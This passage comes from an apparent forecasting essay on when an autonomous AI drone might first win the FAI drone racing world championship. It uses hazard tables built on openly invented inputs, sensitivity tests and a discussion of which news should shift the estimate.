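Together these make 5.4%. Dividing by the 99.5% chance that no AI won in 2027 and multiplying by the 90% chance of entry gives an e of 4.9%. Repeating the step for each later edition produces this table, in which every figure rests on the invented inputs:

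| Edition | e | w | r | Hazard | First win in this edition | First win by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.7% | 20% | 95% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2029 | 4.9% | 45% | 95% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 2031 | 5.7% | 70% | 95% | 3.8% | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| 2033 | 5.0% | 70% | 95% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| 2035 | 4.7% | 70% | 95% | 3.1% | 2.8% | 12.2% |
| 2037 | 4.6% | 70% | 95% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 14.9% |

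The championship isn't held in the years in between, so an AI can't win it then. The entry factor falls after 2031 because by then an AI would probably win soon after being admitted. If no AI has won, the championship is probably still closed to AIs.

From 2037 the hazard settles at about 3% per edition, which is the chance that FAI opens the championship. The total passes 50% at the 24th edition, in 2073. The 80% interval runs from 2035, when the total passes 10%, to 2179, when it passes 90%. The chance that no AI has won by 2100 is one in three.

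The 12% chance of a win by 2035 is a more useful result than the 2073 date. That date depends on a 3% chance staying the same for half a century, in a sport that held its first world championship in 2018, so nobody should treat it as a prediction about that year.

### Changing one assumption at a time

| Change | Median | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2073 | |
| FAI admits AIs from 2027 | 2031 | 42 years earlier |
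| An exhibition at the championship counts | 2031 | 42 years earlier |
| Any race against champion pilots outside a laboratory counts | April 2025 | 48 years earlier |
| Everyone must fly identical drones | 2083 | 10 years later |
| AIs' chances of winning are half as large | 2077 | 4 years later |
| Chance of opening is 10% per edition | 2041 | 32 years earlier |
| Chance of opening is 1% per edition | 2165 | 92 years later |
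| Each edition has a 5% chance of never taking place, which ends the championship | None | |

If the championship is open to AI from 2027, the chance of a first win is 17% in that year and 49% by 2029, just short of the 50% that would make 2029 the median. The 80% interval narrows to 2027–2033. Nearly all the uncertainty in the main forecast therefore comes from FAI's rules.

**Exhibition accepted.** The first version of this change assumes a 30% chance that each championship includes an exhibition between an AI and the new champion. The AI's chance of winning that exhibition is 60% in 2027, 80% in 2029 and 90% after that. These numbers are invented. MAVLab's victory in April 2025 already meets the looser version, so that version needs no forecast.

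**Identical hardware.** FAI lets people bring their own drones within its limits on weight and size, so an ordinary victory would not satisfy this condition. If a quarter (another invented figure) of the editions open to AIs used one standard drone, r would drop from 95% to about 24%. The calculation leaves w unchanged, though a standard drone would probably raise it, because the human pilots' drones would carry a computer they do not need.

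Halving the AIs' chances of winning delays the median by only two editions. An AI that wins 35% of the championships it enters will usually win one within a few attempts, a short time compared with the wait for a rule change. Refining the lap-time data would therefore barely improve this forecast.

The last row assumes that a championship that fails to take place never returns. An AI then has only a 35% chance of ever winning the title, so there is no median. This may be the most realistic version, since FAI has held so few editions and had none on its calendar in mid-2026.

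### Comparing it with simpler forecasts

Under the rule of succession, four editions without an AI champion imply a 1/6 chance (17%) that an AI wins the next one. The rule gives a 50% chance of an AI win by 2035, after five more editions, while the full calculation gives 12%. The rule is far too optimistic here because no AI could enter any of those four editions. It was more useful for estimating how often competition rules change.

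Public predictions about drone racing have mostly been about ability. In 2017, Air & Space advised its readers to bet on the machine in the long term, but gave no date. That advice was sound, judging by the races in Abu Dhabi. It can't be compared with a forecast for the FAI title, because it did not address who could enter.

### What news should change it?

An announcement that FAI will admit autonomous drones in 2029 would change the forecast most, raising the chance of an AI win in that edition from 2% to 38%. A proposal to change the definition of a competitor would be an earlier sign and would raise the chance by less.

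If FAI instead created a separate world title for autonomous drones, the forecast should fall, since the draughts federations did the same to keep Chinook out of the human championship. Lowering the chance that the human championship opens to autonomous drones from 3% to 1% per edition reduces the chance of a win by 2035 from 12% to 4%.

If the organizers announced a date and host for the next championship, you could use that date instead of the assumed schedule. You could also lower your estimate of the probability that the championship has ended.

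Another AI victory over Kim or Hashimoto should change the forecast only a little, even if it is widely publicized. It would raise w, which has little effect on the date, and it might make FAI less willing to let AIs in. The forecast should change more if AIs finish reliably in a race where several AIs and several pilots share the track, because FAI is unlikely to admit drones that keep flying into other entrants.

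The 3% should also go up if another organiser, MultiGP, lets an AI try to qualify for its championship, because FAI would then have a precedent from its own sport. MultiGP has held the championship for eleven years and scheduled the 2026 edition for October in Dallas, with invitations for the defending champion and the top 64 pilots from a season of qualifying races. An AI win there would not count as winning the FAI title.
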